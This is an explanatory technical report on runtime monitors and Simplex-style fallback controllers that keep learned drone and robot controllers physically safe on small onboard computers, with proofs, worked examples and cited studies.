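# Runtime monitors and safe fallbacks for learned robot and drone controllers on small computers

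## What is being watched, and how small is the monitor's budget?

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a robot as it runs and hands control to a simpler, better-understood controller when danger is near. Engineers use such monitors on aircraft, cars and walking robots. Interest has grown as neural networks have taken over more of the control, because nobody can fully check one beforehand. The monitor usually has to run on board because a radio link can lag or drop out, and it often gets only a small fraction of the network's computing power. How much it can catch with so little computing power depends a good deal on the kind of failure and how quickly it develops.

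### One control cycle

A hovering drone corrects itself hundreds of times a second. When a gust tips a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadcopter made by Bitcraze, its gyroscope measures the rotation and its accelerometer measures the change in acceleration. The state estimator combines these readings into an estimate of the drone's state, meaning its position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation. The controller compares that estimate with the target and calculates a correction. The software then converts the correction into a power level for each of the four motors, a step Bitcraze calls power distribution. The sensors measure the resulting movement, and the cycle repeats.

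Bitcraze's *Controllers in the Crazyflie* describes a default controller with three layers. The outermost layer runs at 100 Hz, compares position and velocity with their targets, and outputs the tilt that would correct the error. The second layer turns that tilt into a desired rate of rotation, and the third turns the rate into motor commands. Both run at 500 Hz. *Controller Diagrams* shows much the same layers in PX4, an open-source autopilot for larger drones. Most of PX4's motion-sensor drivers take readings at 1 kHz and publish them at 250 Hz. Its navigation software, which decides where to go next, runs considerably slower.

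These rates limit each control cycle to 2 milliseconds at 500 Hz and 10 milliseconds at 100 Hz. A monitor that checks every command must share that time with the controller or run alongside it on another processor.

### Why nobody can settle the network's safety in advance

A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into robot commands. Training adjusts the network's weights until it scores well, usually in simulation or on recorded demonstrations, so its designers never write down the rule it follows. Such a network can work at any layer of the control cycle. A small one may replace the whole cascade and compute each rotor's thrust directly from the estimated state. A vision-language-action model (VLA) works at a much higher layer. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces motions that conventional motor loops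 carry out.

Showing that a learned controller rarely fails can take a very long time if the only method is to run it and count failures. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the benchmark from commercial aviation, where "extremely improbable" means a probability of about one in a billion flight hours. By a standard statistical rule, showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes roughly three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand drones flying day and night. Few robots have to meet the aviation figure, but showing a rate of one failure in a million hours would still take that fleet four months, and the count would start again each time the network was retrained.

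Formal verification replaces the counting with a mathematical proof that covers every input in some range. Researchers have produced such proofs for some neural controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Even with better proof software, a proof would still concern a model of the robot, and the guarantee no longer holds where the real robot departs far enough from that model. For a network that works from a camera, the proof would also need a mathematical description of every image the camera might capture, which nobody has.

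Runtime assurance, a family of designs that Hobbs and colleagues survey, places a monitor and a fallback controller that engineers can verify between the unverified network and the motors. The monitor checks the robot's state, the network's commands, or the network's internal signals. When it detects a problem, the fallback takes over, for instance by leveling the drone and holding it in a hover. In the well-known Simplex architecture, one of these designs, the fallback replaces the learned controller outright. Because the monitor and fallback only have to keep the robot safe, engineers can verify them without understanding the network and don't have to repeat the work each time someone retrains it. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

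### Two errors and two kinds of failure

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs that trigger it. Its missed-failure rate is the share of failing runs that do not trigger it in time. For example, if a drone needs 200 milliseconds to level out, an alarm 50 milliseconds before impact counts as a miss.

When failures are rare, a monitor with a low error rate can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 10 flights in 1,000 would end in a crash, and that the monitor catches all 10 with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will also interrupt about 50 of the 990 safe flights, so about five in six interventions are unnecessary. Engineers call a monitor conservative to the extent that it intervenes when the learned controller would have been fine. Frequent checks add to the problem. A monitor running at 100 Hz makes 360,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per million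 checks interrupts the robot about every three hours.

Both rates depend on what counts as a failure. A crash is a safety failure, and engineers can often use a few limits on the robot's state to define when one is near. For example, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) treats its quadrotor as unsafe if it strays 4 metres from the origin along either horizontal axis, rolls or pitches beyond 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees), or rotates faster than 2 radians per second. Checking these limits takes a few comparisons on numbers that the state estimator already supplies. Detecting danger early enough to recover takes more computation, but still only arithmetic on the same numbers.

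A robot arm can drop a cup while staying within its joint and speed limits. To detect this kind of task failure, a monitor needs either the camera image and some representation of the instructed task, or access to the learned controller's internal signals. It also needs a response other than stopping the arm, which protects bystanders but doesn't recover the cup.

### What the monitor may spend

The monitor's budget is the share of the robot's computing time, memory and power that it may use. Time per cycle matters most, and the worst-case execution time (an upper bound on how long the code can take on the given hardware) matters more than the average. A check that usually takes one millisecond but occasionally takes twenty will eventually raise an alarm after the command has reached the motors. Memory limits the size of the table, map or network the monitor can hold, and on a small drone,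 the power used for computing shortens the flight.

A monitor's budget includes its access to sensors, which is easy to overlook. A monitor that relies only on the state estimate will repeat the estimator's mistakes. For example, if the estimate puts the drone at 2 metres when it is really at half a metre, the altitude check passes. An independent range sensor would expose the error, but it adds weight and wiring. The budget also includes the effort available to verify the monitor itself. A large neural network may catch more problems than a simpler monitor, but it is hard to verify, like the learned controller it monitors.

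The monitor's budget depends on the chip. The smallest class is the microcontroller, a complete computer on one low-power chip, such as the nRF54L series from Nordic Semiconductor. A flight controller is a board with a faster microcontroller and motion sensors. Holybro's Pixhawk 6X, described in its *Technical Specification*, is typical. Large networks run on embedded GPU modules, which put a graphics processor and its memory on a board about the size of a hand. NVIDIA (2025) gives the figures for its Jetson Thor modules in a data sheet last revised in February 2026. Some robot and car chips also contain a small separate processor for safety functions, and NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes the one in the company's Orin chip.

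| Class | Example | Processor | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Nordic Semiconductor nRF54L series | One 128 MHz core | 256 KB |
| Flight controller | Holybro Pixhawk 6X | One 480 MHz core, plus a 72 MHz processor for input and output | 1 MB, plus 64 KB |
| Safety processor | NVIDIA Orin safety island | Four processors, each a pair of cores in lockstep | 512 KB each, plus 3 MB shared |
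| Embedded GPU module | NVIDIA Jetson T5000 | 2,560-core GPU and 14-core CPU | 128 GB |

The Jetson module has about half a million times the working memory of the microcontroller and can draw up to 130 watts. Its safety island has about 5 MB of memory in total, closer to the flight controller's than to that of the GPU beside it. NVIDIA rates the island at about 10,000 million instructions per second, or about 100 million per cycle of a 100 Hz loop. That is ample for checking limits on a state estimate but very little for running a large network on camera images.

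The safety processor is small but designed to be reliable. Its two cores run the same instructions in lockstep while circuitry compares their results, which reveals when a hardware fault makes one core miscalculate. The comparison does not reveal bugs in the monitor's code, because both cores execute them identically. In its newer Thor chip, NVIDIA gives the safety island its own power rail and clocks, so that a fault elsewhere is less likely to stop the monitor. Other chipmakers use similar designs. Qualcomm's *Key features* (2026) lists four real-time cores, which can run in lockstep pairs, beside an AI processor rated at up to 100 trillion operations per second. Texas Instruments includes a lockstep pair in its Jacinto 7 chips to monitor safety-critical functions.

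However, a GPU module may not have a usable safety processor. According to a reply in *Function Safety*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the safety elements are not enabled on commercial Jetson AGX Orin modules, but NVIDIA offers them on its industrial IGX line. A developer with a commercial module may have to run the monitor on the flight controller or on the same processor as the network it checks.

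### Shrinking the controller instead

All of this assumes that the learned controller is large. Learned controllers often have hundreds of thousands of weights, but in October 2026 Cao and colleagues asked how small one could be and still fly a quadrotor. Their controllers have two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each, giving about 20 weights in the smallest and roughly 1,600 in the largest.

Standard reinforcement learning does badly at these sizes, so they used an evolution strategy, a form of guided trial and error. The program takes the current weights θ, draws a set of random nudges ζ, and makes two variants of the network from each nudge, one with the nudge added and one with it subtracted. It runs every variant through simulated flights and gives each a score h, which rises with performance and falls with every breach of a safety limit. Then it moves the weights towards the nudges that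 helped:

θ ← θ + (α/t) · Σ (h₊ − h₋) ζ

Here h₊ and h₋ are the scores of the two variants made from one nudge, t is the number of variants, α sets the step size, and the sum is over all nudges.

The program then runs a statistical check, simulating the trained network's flight in random scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of sensor and motor noise. A scenario counts as failed if the network breaks a safety limit or scores below a performance floor, so the check covers task failures as well as crashes. Detecting these failures takes little computation because the simulator has the true state and a formula for success. The program adds any failed scenarios to the training set and resumes training. Once the network passes, the program widens the range of starting states and tries again.

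A network that passes is guaranteed, with 99% confidence, to fail in at most 1% of scenarios drawn from the same distribution. Completing 459 random runs without a failure would be enough to support a claim this strong. The guarantee is far weaker than one of at most one failure in a billion hours, and it holds only as far as the simulator matches the real machine.

On cartpole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances an upright pole, all five network sizes passed. On the quadrotor, three of the five passed at 50 Hz and four at 100 Hz, and only the smallest networks failed. No quadrotor network trained by the reinforcement-learning method used for comparison passed. The quadrotor required more than ten hours of computing before deployment, on a cluster of up to 1,000 processor cores.

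Cao and colleagues also trained a hybrid, in which a small network adds corrections to a fixed linear controller designed from an approximate model of the robot. The hybrid did better in simulation, where all five sizes passed the statistical check on the quadrotor at both rates. On the real machines, it oscillated on the cartpole and crashed the quadrotor at both rates, while the best purely learned network steadied the cartpole and flew the quadrotor through its waypoints in an indoor cage without further training. Cao and colleagues blame the hybrid's linear part, whose model did not match the real aircraft closely enough. This is a concern for fallback design, because a simple linear controller built on an approximate model is a natural choice for a fallback. The crashes show that a statistical check in simulation can miss this kind of fault, though they do not show that the linear controller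 would have failed by itself.

They measured memory, time and power use separately, on a 128 MHz Nordic microcontroller that did not fly. The networks used 0.5 to 7.5 kB of program memory and took 10 to 259 microseconds per decision, at most 2.6% of a 100 Hz cycle. In a 500 Hz loop, the largest would use about 13% of each cycle. The timing hardly varied, with a standard deviation under 25 nanoseconds across 1,000 runs, because the code performs the same operations whatever the input. A standard deviation does not bound the worst case, but for code this regular the worst case is probably only slightly slower than the measured times. The chip drew about one milliwatt.

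When such a network can do the task, the mismatch between controller and monitor mostly disappears. The network leaves over 97% of each 100 Hz cycle free on one of the weakest chips in use, so a monitor could use several times as much computation as the controller it checks.

The tasks in the study were narrow, though. The networks received 4 numbers on the cartpole and 12 on the quadrotor, all describing the robot's motion relative to its target. They had no camera, and the tasks involved no obstacles, grasping or instructions. Developers still use VLAs for tasks such as finding and picking up a cup, and NVIDIA lists VLAs among the intended workloads of its 40-to-130-watt IGX Thor modules. When the controller is a VLA, the monitor is still much smaller than it.

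## Why can a simple monitor keep a complex controller safe?

The Simplex architecture was first designed to change the software on machines that had to keep running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), a report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a factory whose research department had found a way to raise the yield and quality of its product. The new method worked on a pilot plant and needed only simple changes to the control logic, but the line manager wouldn't install it. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down.

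Critical systems usually ran copies of one program on several computers and acted on the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a bug, because every copy has the same bug. Majority voting also makes upgrades difficult. The old program outvotes the new one if engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, but if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new program makes the system fail.

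Sha and colleagues dropped the requirement that the programs agree. Their design keeps a trusted safety controller on the machine and lets the new controller behave differently as long as the physical equipment stays within its operating limits. They demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a moving cart. Audience members could rewrite the new controller while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse.

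Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapor-deposition process used in making semiconductors. Neural networks came into this work the same year, as part of the switching rule rather than as the monitored controller. Ferreira and Krogh (1998), in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, used the networks' outputs to choose between controllers for a submerged vessel.

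### Guarding a sorting program

Lui Sha, the first author of the 1995 report, later explained the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In the example, engineers have proved that BubbleSort, a slow, simple routine, is correct, but they cannot prove the same of a faster routine they would like to use. A small verified program holds the list and lets the fast routine rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast routine finishes, the verified program checks in one pass that the items are in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out before the fast routine finishes, BubbleSort sorts the list.

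Checking that 1,000 items are in order takes 999 comparisons, while sorting them with BubbleSort may take about half a million. The check still catches every error, because "in order" has an exact definition that can be tested in one pass. The result is correct whatever does the fast sorting, which Sha notes could be a person.

Why rely on something simple, when the same money could buy two more sophisticated programs and a vote? Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of that name, gives a rough model of the tradeoff. The chance P that a program runs for a time t without failing is

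P = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Suppose one program gets the whole budget and reaches 90%. Three rival versions with a third of the budget each would reach 73%, and a majority of them would be right 82% of the time. Voting wins only when the single program would already be above about 95%, and even then only if the versions fail independently, which no known method ensures. By the same formula, a component one-tenth as complex would reach 97% on a third of the budget. The formula is an assumption and not a measured law, but it makes clear why Sha would put the effort into one small component.

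A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's solution is to check where the command would take the machine. If the simple controller could still control the machine safely from there, the command goes through, whether or not it is a good one. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

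### Safe now and safe later

Let x stand for the robot's state. Engineers write each safety limit as a function φ that is zero or positive while the robot respects the limit. One such function might be the distance to the nearest wall. The safe set S contains the states that respect every limit:

S = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every limit i}

Being in S is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues, who call S the constraint set, describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking can save it. The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, the recoverable set R, which depends on what the fallback controller can do:

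R = {x : if the fallback runs from x onwards, the state stays in S forever}

This has to hold for every disturbance the engineers allowed for, such as a gust. Every state x in R is also in S, because the run starts at x.

At each check, the learned controller outputs a command u. Let N(x, u) be the set of all states that the robot could pass through if u goes to the motors, up to the next moment at which the fallback could take over. Computing a set like this is called reachability analysis. The switching condition is then:

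send u if N(x, u) ⊆ R; otherwise run the fallback

The symbol ⊆ means "lies entirely inside".

We can prove by induction on the checks that this keeps the robot safe. Suppose the robot is in R at some check. If the monitor sends u, every state up to and including the next check lies in R, and therefore in S. If the monitor runs the fallback instead, the robot stays in S by the definition of R. It also stays in R, because running the fallback from any later state continues a run that is safe forever. In both cases the robot is in R at the next check, so a robot that starts in R never leaves S.

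This proof does not depend on the network, so it holds whether the command u comes from a network with 20 weights, one with several billion, or a random number generator. The monitor's workload depends on how the robot moves and how many numbers describe its state, so it need not grow with the size of the controller. A microcontroller can therefore, in principle, monitor a network that needs a GPU.

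Engineers can seldom compute R exactly. Underestimating R is still safe because the monitor just switches earlier than it needs to, and how much performance this loses depends on how they compute the estimate. The proof no longer holds if they overestimate R.

### What a slow monitor costs

For a drone flying straight at an obstacle, with stopping as the fallback, the recoverable set comes down to one inequality. Braking from speed v at a deceleration a takes v²/2a metres. If the total reaction delay is τ, counted from the obstacle coming into view to the drone starting to brake, the drone covers another vτ metres in that time. It can stop within a clear distance D if

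vτ + v²/2a ≤ D

Take a drone with a speed cap of 8 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². Braking alone takes 8 metres. A delay of 0.065 seconds adds 0.52 metres, and a delay of 0.75 seconds adds 6 metres. If the drone can see 10 metres ahead and the obstacle is standing still, solving the inequality for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²τ² + 2aD) − aτ

| Total reaction delay | Distance needed to stop from 8 m/s | Highest safe speed with 10 m of clear view |
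|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 0.065 s | 8.52 m | 8.7 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 10 m | 8.0 m/s |
| 0.75 s | 14 m | 6.4 m/s |

The slow monitor is as safe as the fast one if the engineers set the speed limit for the drone's actual delay. However, the drone has to stay at 6.4 m/s with the slow monitor, instead of the 8 m/s cap it can reach with the fast one, so covering 100 metres takes about 15.5 seconds instead of 12.5.

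A delay is dangerous when the engineers haven't accounted for it. Suppose they allow 8 m/s because they believe the delay is 0.065 seconds, but it is actually 0.75 seconds. The drone travels 6 of the 10 metres to the obstacle before it starts to brake, and hits it at about 5.7 m/s.

Making the monitor faster also stops raising the allowed speed fairly soon. In this example, any delay up to a quarter of a second allows the full 8 m/s. Even without the speed cap, removing the 0.065-second delay would add only about 0.26 m/s, while extending the sensor's range by one metre would add about 0.44 m/s. A designer with a weak processor might therefore gain more from a longer-range sensor than from a faster chip.

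### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the real robot to start inside R and to meet five other conditions. This report later discusses how those five fail in practice.

- The dynamics model has to cover everything the robot might do, disturbances included, or N(x, u) will be too small. Damage can invalidate a model that was accurate when the robot left the workshop. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that a physical failure may change the dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.
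- The state estimate has to be right to within a known error. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, points out that Simplex could not have kept the early pendulum upright if a sensor had been faulty.
- The check and the switch have to finish on time, even if the learned controller hangs or hogs the processor. One of the remedies that Sha and colleagues offered in 1995 was to give the safety controller a higher priority than the software it guards. The learned controller must also be unable to corrupt the monitor's or the fallback's memory.
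- The actuators have to deliver what the fallback asks for. If the drone in the example can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 10.7 metres to stop from 8 m/s, which is more than it can see.
- The fallback has to work from every state in R, and keep working indefinitely.

Engineers can handle errors of a known size by adding a margin. If the range sensor may be off by half a metre, they can treat 10 metres of clear view as 9.5, which lowers the fast monitor's limit from 8.7 to 8.5 m/s. The proof fails when an error is larger than the margin.

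Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, observe that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule without showing how to get them. The safety guarantee depends on proving that the fallback is safe for unlimited time, which is difficult partly because small overestimates accumulate as the analysis extends further into the future.

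### Replacing the advance proof with a stored plan

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for that advance proof. Their monitor does not have to know that the fallback works from every state in R. In each cycle it checks one particular escape plan from the state the robot is in, and it keeps the last plan that passed until a new one passes. A cycle runs as follows:

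1. The learned controller outputs a command for the current state.
2. The fallback controller builds a candidate plan, which is a list of commands that begins with the learned controller's command. For a drone, the rest of the list might brake to a stop and then hover.
3. The monitor works out where the plan would lead. If the robot's behavior is fully predictable, one simulation is enough. If there is uncertainty, the monitor computes the set of states the robot could reach. It accepts the plan only if the robot stays within its limits throughout and could then repeat the last command forever without leaving them.
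4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and keeps the stored plan.
5. The robot carries out the first command of whichever plan is now stored. The monitor deletes that command from the list, unless it is the only one left, in which case the robot goes on repeating it.

The proof is again by induction, but on the plan instead of the state. The robot has to start with a plan that is safe forever, such as staying at rest. After that, the stored plan is always either a new one that has passed the check or the unused part of an older one that passed. The learned controller and the fallback can therefore both be wrong at any moment without endangering the robot, as long as the monitor and its model of the robot are right.

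A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy this proof, but the robot would never do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove a result about performance. The learned controller keeps control the whole time if each of its commands leaves some escape open, the fallback finds an escape plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every plan that is actually safe. In practice, fallbacks miss some escape plans and monitors reject some safe ones, and each of these errors causes an unnecessary intervention.

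Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two sets of simulations. In one, robots started around a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers planned by solving an optimization problem at each step, not by using a neural network, and the researchers made them unreliable by cutting the number of iterations. With seven robots, the fallback's plan at the eleventh step contained two paths that crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan moved the robots safely apart. With twelve robots, the monitor switched to the stored plan ten times, and every robot still reached its target. The closest any two robots came was 1.724 units.

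The other simulations reversed the usual roles by using neural networks as the fallback. Up to fifteen F-16s started around a circle as much as 90,000 feet across. The main controller steered each one straight toward the opposite side, so they would all meet in the middle. The fallback was a set of networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had compressed its rules into networks because the original lookup table took hundreds of gigabytes. Most analysis of the system had considered only two aircraft at a time.

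With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. With a monitor enforcing a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the monitored aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart by circling as if in a roundabout, a pattern nobody had programmed. With four aircraft, the monitor improved performance. The networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the monitored aircraft came as close as 1,600 feet and flew much straighter paths.

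These results depend on the test for a safe ending, which replaces much of the old advance proof. For the F-16s, the monitor waits until the aircraft are flying nearly level and the distance between every pair has been growing for several seconds. This test is sound if the aircraft then hold a straight course at constant speed, because a growing distance never shrinks under those conditions. For the robots, the monitor only requires that the straight lines along which they would coast do not cross. This is slightly too weak, because a fast robot could coast past a slow one at less than 1.7 units without their lines crossing. No robots came that close in the reported runs, but an error of this kind in the monitor would invalidate the guarantee.

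Black-Box Simplex also needs more computation at runtime. If engineers have worked out R in advance as a formula, an ordinary Simplex monitor may need only a few operations per check. The black-box version needs a new plan from the fallback in every cycle and has to trace that plan to its end. Memory is a minor concern, since a twelve-step plan for seven robots fits in less than a kilobyte, but computing time can be a serious one. For the seven robots, computing the reachable states took about 1.5 milliseconds of a 300-millisecond step with uncertain sensors, and 2 milliseconds with random disturbances. These times are from a laptop with a 2.7 GHz processor, not a flight controller.

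The F-16 simulation needed much more computation. On the same laptop, it ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. In those two seconds, running one simulation at a time, the laptop could simulate about 37 seconds of flight for three aircraft but only about 7 seconds for fifteen. An aircraft starting 45,000 feet from the middle of the circle needs about 56 seconds to get there. The simulations show that the logic works, but they don't show that it could run fast enough on board, although faster code would help a good deal.

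If a check takes too long, the robot follows its stored plan and stays safe, so slow computing again reduces only performance. When there is uncertainty, looking further ahead also makes the monitor reject more plans that would have been safe. A stored plan is a fixed list of commands with no corrections along the way, so the range of places where the robot might end up widens with every step.

### Properties that are not sets of states

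These proofs all show that a robot stays inside a set of states, but many things people want from robots are not a matter of staying inside a set. A robot can bring the blue cup instead of the red one without leaving S. In Sha's sorting example, the check covers everything that matters about the result, and BubbleSort finishes the job if the fast routine fails. On a robot, the monitor usually checks only for danger, and the fallback usually cannot finish the task.

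Engineers can make a monitor enforce some goals by adding variables to the state it checks. For rules with a deadline, such as "after a low-battery warning, reach the charger within 60 seconds", Maderbacher and colleagues add a clock to the state, so that missing the deadline becomes a forbidden state like any other. They know of no earlier Simplex design that enforced such rules. Someone must still define success using quantities that the monitor can measure, which is easy for a charger at a known position and much harder for "tidy the kitchen".

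Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using Simplex for robots that run on VLAs and similar large models. They want such robots to keep an explicit description of nearby objects and how they relate, so that a monitor could test conditions such as whether the object in the gripper is the red cup. They acknowledge that a monitor still could not check properties that depend on hidden physical states, on the future, or on calculations too slow for the control cycle. Another difficulty is that the description would come largely from neural networks interpreting camera images, so the proof's assumption of an accurate state estimate would depend on networks that nobody has fully verified.

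## How much performance does a cheaper safety check cost?

A monitor that covers only part of the recoverable set stops some commands that would have been safe. A short onboard check can still be fairly accurate if engineers do much of the computing beforehand on a workstation. The robot then only has to evaluate a formula. This works best when the surroundings don't change and a few numbers can describe the robot. A robot that encounters new obstacles has to do more of the computing itself.

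### An ellipsoid computed in advance

The simplest check tests whether the state lies inside an ellipsoid, an oval region that can have any number of dimensions:

x′Px ≤ 1

Here x lists the robot's state as deviations from a resting point, such as a steady hover, x′ is the same list written as a row, and P is a fixed table of numbers. If the state is a position error p and a velocity v, the test is P₁₁p² + 2P₁₂pv + P₂₂v² ≤ 1. Because of the middle term, a drone drifting away from its target can score worse than one moving back towards it.

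Engineers choose P so that the robot cannot leave the ellipsoid while the fallback is in control. They describe the robot under the fallback with the linear model ẋ = Ax, where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes. They pick a matrix Q for which x′Qx is positive everywhere except at the resting point, and solve A′P + PA = −Q for P. In this model, x′Px changes at the rate −x′Qx, so it falls until the robot comes to rest. They then scale P until the ellipsoid fits within the safety limits and the range where the linear model holds.

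With n numbers in the state, the test takes n² + n multiplications, which is 20 for a 4-state robot such as a cartpole and 156 for a 12-state quadrotor. Because P is symmetric, careful coding can reduce these to 14 and 90. The monitor also has to predict the state that the proposed command would lead to. A linear prediction adds about 20 multiplications for a cartpole with one motor and 192 for a quadrotor with four. The full quadrotor check therefore takes fewer than 350 multiplications, while the largest of the tiny quadrotor networks that Cao and colleagues trained takes about 1,600.

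An ellipsoid often fits the recoverable set poorly because it is symmetric about its center and the set often isn't. If a drone hovers one metre from a wall on its left, an ellipsoid centered on the hover point can extend only one metre to the right, even if the space there is open. Ellipsoids also fit badly into corners, and this gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows. If the fallback could recover from every state in a box, with a separate limit on each state variable, the largest ellipsoid inside that box would fill 79% of it in two dimensions, 31% in four and 0.03% in twelve. These percentages overstate the practical loss for a well-controlled robot, which spends most of its time near the center, but a drone flying aggressively does not stay there.

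Using a single ellipsoid causes a further loss. It has to be valid in every condition the robot may meet, such as every curve in its path, so the worst condition determines its size (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*).

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate replaces the ellipsoid with a function h that can have a more flexible shape. It has to satisfy two conditions:

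h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state

ḣ(x) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) ≥ 0, with the fallback in control

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The second condition lets h fall, but only more slowly as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. Every state with h ≥ 0 is therefore recoverable. The ellipsoid is the special case h(x) = 1 − x′Px.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, start from such an ellipsoid and let an optimization program expand it into other shapes. They call their design BC-Simplex. Its main contribution is a way to derive the switching condition from h without computing reachable sets on board. For a proposed command u and a control period η, the monitor estimates the value that h will have at the end of the period:

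ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + ḣη + ḧη²/2 + …

This is a Taylor series, cut off after a few terms. Beforehand, the engineers work out λ(u), the largest error that cutting it off can cause within the robot's normal operating range. They also work out how far each state variable can move in one period. The fallback takes over if either of these holds:

- ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, so the command might lead to an unrecoverable state.
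- The state is so close to the edge of the operating range that it might leave it within one period, which would make the error bound invalid.

One step of their proof is loose because the estimate applies only to the end of the period, and h could in principle fall below zero and recover before then. This is unlikely to matter over their 3.2-millisecond period, but a slower monitor would need a bound that covers the whole period.

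Damare and colleagues tested BC-Simplex on a simulated microgrid, a small power grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The learned controller had about 199,000 weights and had to keep the solar panels' output within 3% of a reference voltage. The barrier certificates were polynomials with 41 to 92 terms, depending on which generators were connected. To measure how conservative the monitor was, the researchers replaced the learned controller with a dummy that kept pushing the voltage up. On average, the dummy broke the limit after 130.2 control periods without a monitor, and the monitor switched to the fallback after 127.4, about 9 milliseconds earlier. Some of that lead may have been necessary because the fallback needs time to act.

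They then searched 100,000 starting states for small disturbances that would make the network fail, and found 5 to 8 in each of three configurations. The network alone broke the voltage limit in all of these cases, and adding the monitor prevented every violation.

So a check with a few dozen terms can take little computation and be only slightly conservative. It is less clear that this holds for a robot. A general polynomial of degree four has 70 terms in 4 variables but 1,820 in 12. A flight controller could still evaluate that many, but the offline search becomes much harder. The search method that Damare and colleagues used in their tests also requires polynomial equations of motion, although engineers can sometimes rewrite other equations in that form. They also implemented an alternative that trains a small neural network to serve as h and then verifies it with an optimization solver.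 Their switching condition also assumes a model without noise, and few robots meet that assumption.

### Computing reachable states on board

A monitor that computes reachable sets while the robot is running only has to consider the robot's current state, whereas precomputed formulas have to cover every state in advance. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) combines the two approaches. Engineers first compute a modest region in which the fallback is known to be safe forever. The onboard monitor then checks whether the fallback could return the robot to that region from wherever the learned controller's command would take it.

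The algorithm encloses the robot's possible states in a box, with one pair of faces for each state variable:

1. The monitor starts with a small box around the current state, large enough to cover any error in the state estimate.
2. It divides the time ahead into short steps. For each face of the box, it finds the fastest outward speed of any state near that face, and moves the face out by that speed times the length of the step.
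3. It follows the box for one control period under the learned controller's command, and then under the fallback.
4. If the box stays within the safety limits and ends up inside the precomputed region, the command goes through.
5. If not, and there is time left, the monitor halves the step length and starts again. When the time runs out, the fallback takes over.

Shorter steps help because the monitor assumes the worst speed throughout each step. Take a deviation that starts at 1 centimetre and grows at a rate equal to its own size, so that after one second it has reached 2.72 centimetres. Computing an upper bound in this way gives the following results:

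| Steps per second | Upper bound after one second |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 cm |
| 4 | 3.16 cm |
| 8 | 2.91 cm |
| 16 | 2.81 cm |

Each doubling of the work roughly halves the amount by which the bound exceeds the true value. If the safety limit is 3 centimetres, a processor with time for only four steps has to reject the command, while one with time for eight can accept it. Both decisions are safe because every bound is above the true value. Here too, a slow processor reduces only performance, as long as it decides on time.

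Bak and colleagues tried the method on an inverted pendulum whose motor has limited force. Their abstract calls the usable region "227% larger" than with the earlier method, literally more than three times the size. The journal version, *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), says "over twice as large" and reports running the algorithm on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are very small chips. This was the first time anyone had run such a computation in real time on embedded hardware for a hybrid system, one that combines continuous motion with abrupt switches. Researchers later adapted the algorithm for a model race car.

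For a robot with more state variables than a pendulum, the box has more faces to move and fits the set of states the robot can reach less closely. When that set is tilted or curved, the box around it includes corners the robot cannot reach, and the next step of the calculation treats those corners as possible starting points. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. More elaborate shapes reduce it but take longer to compute.

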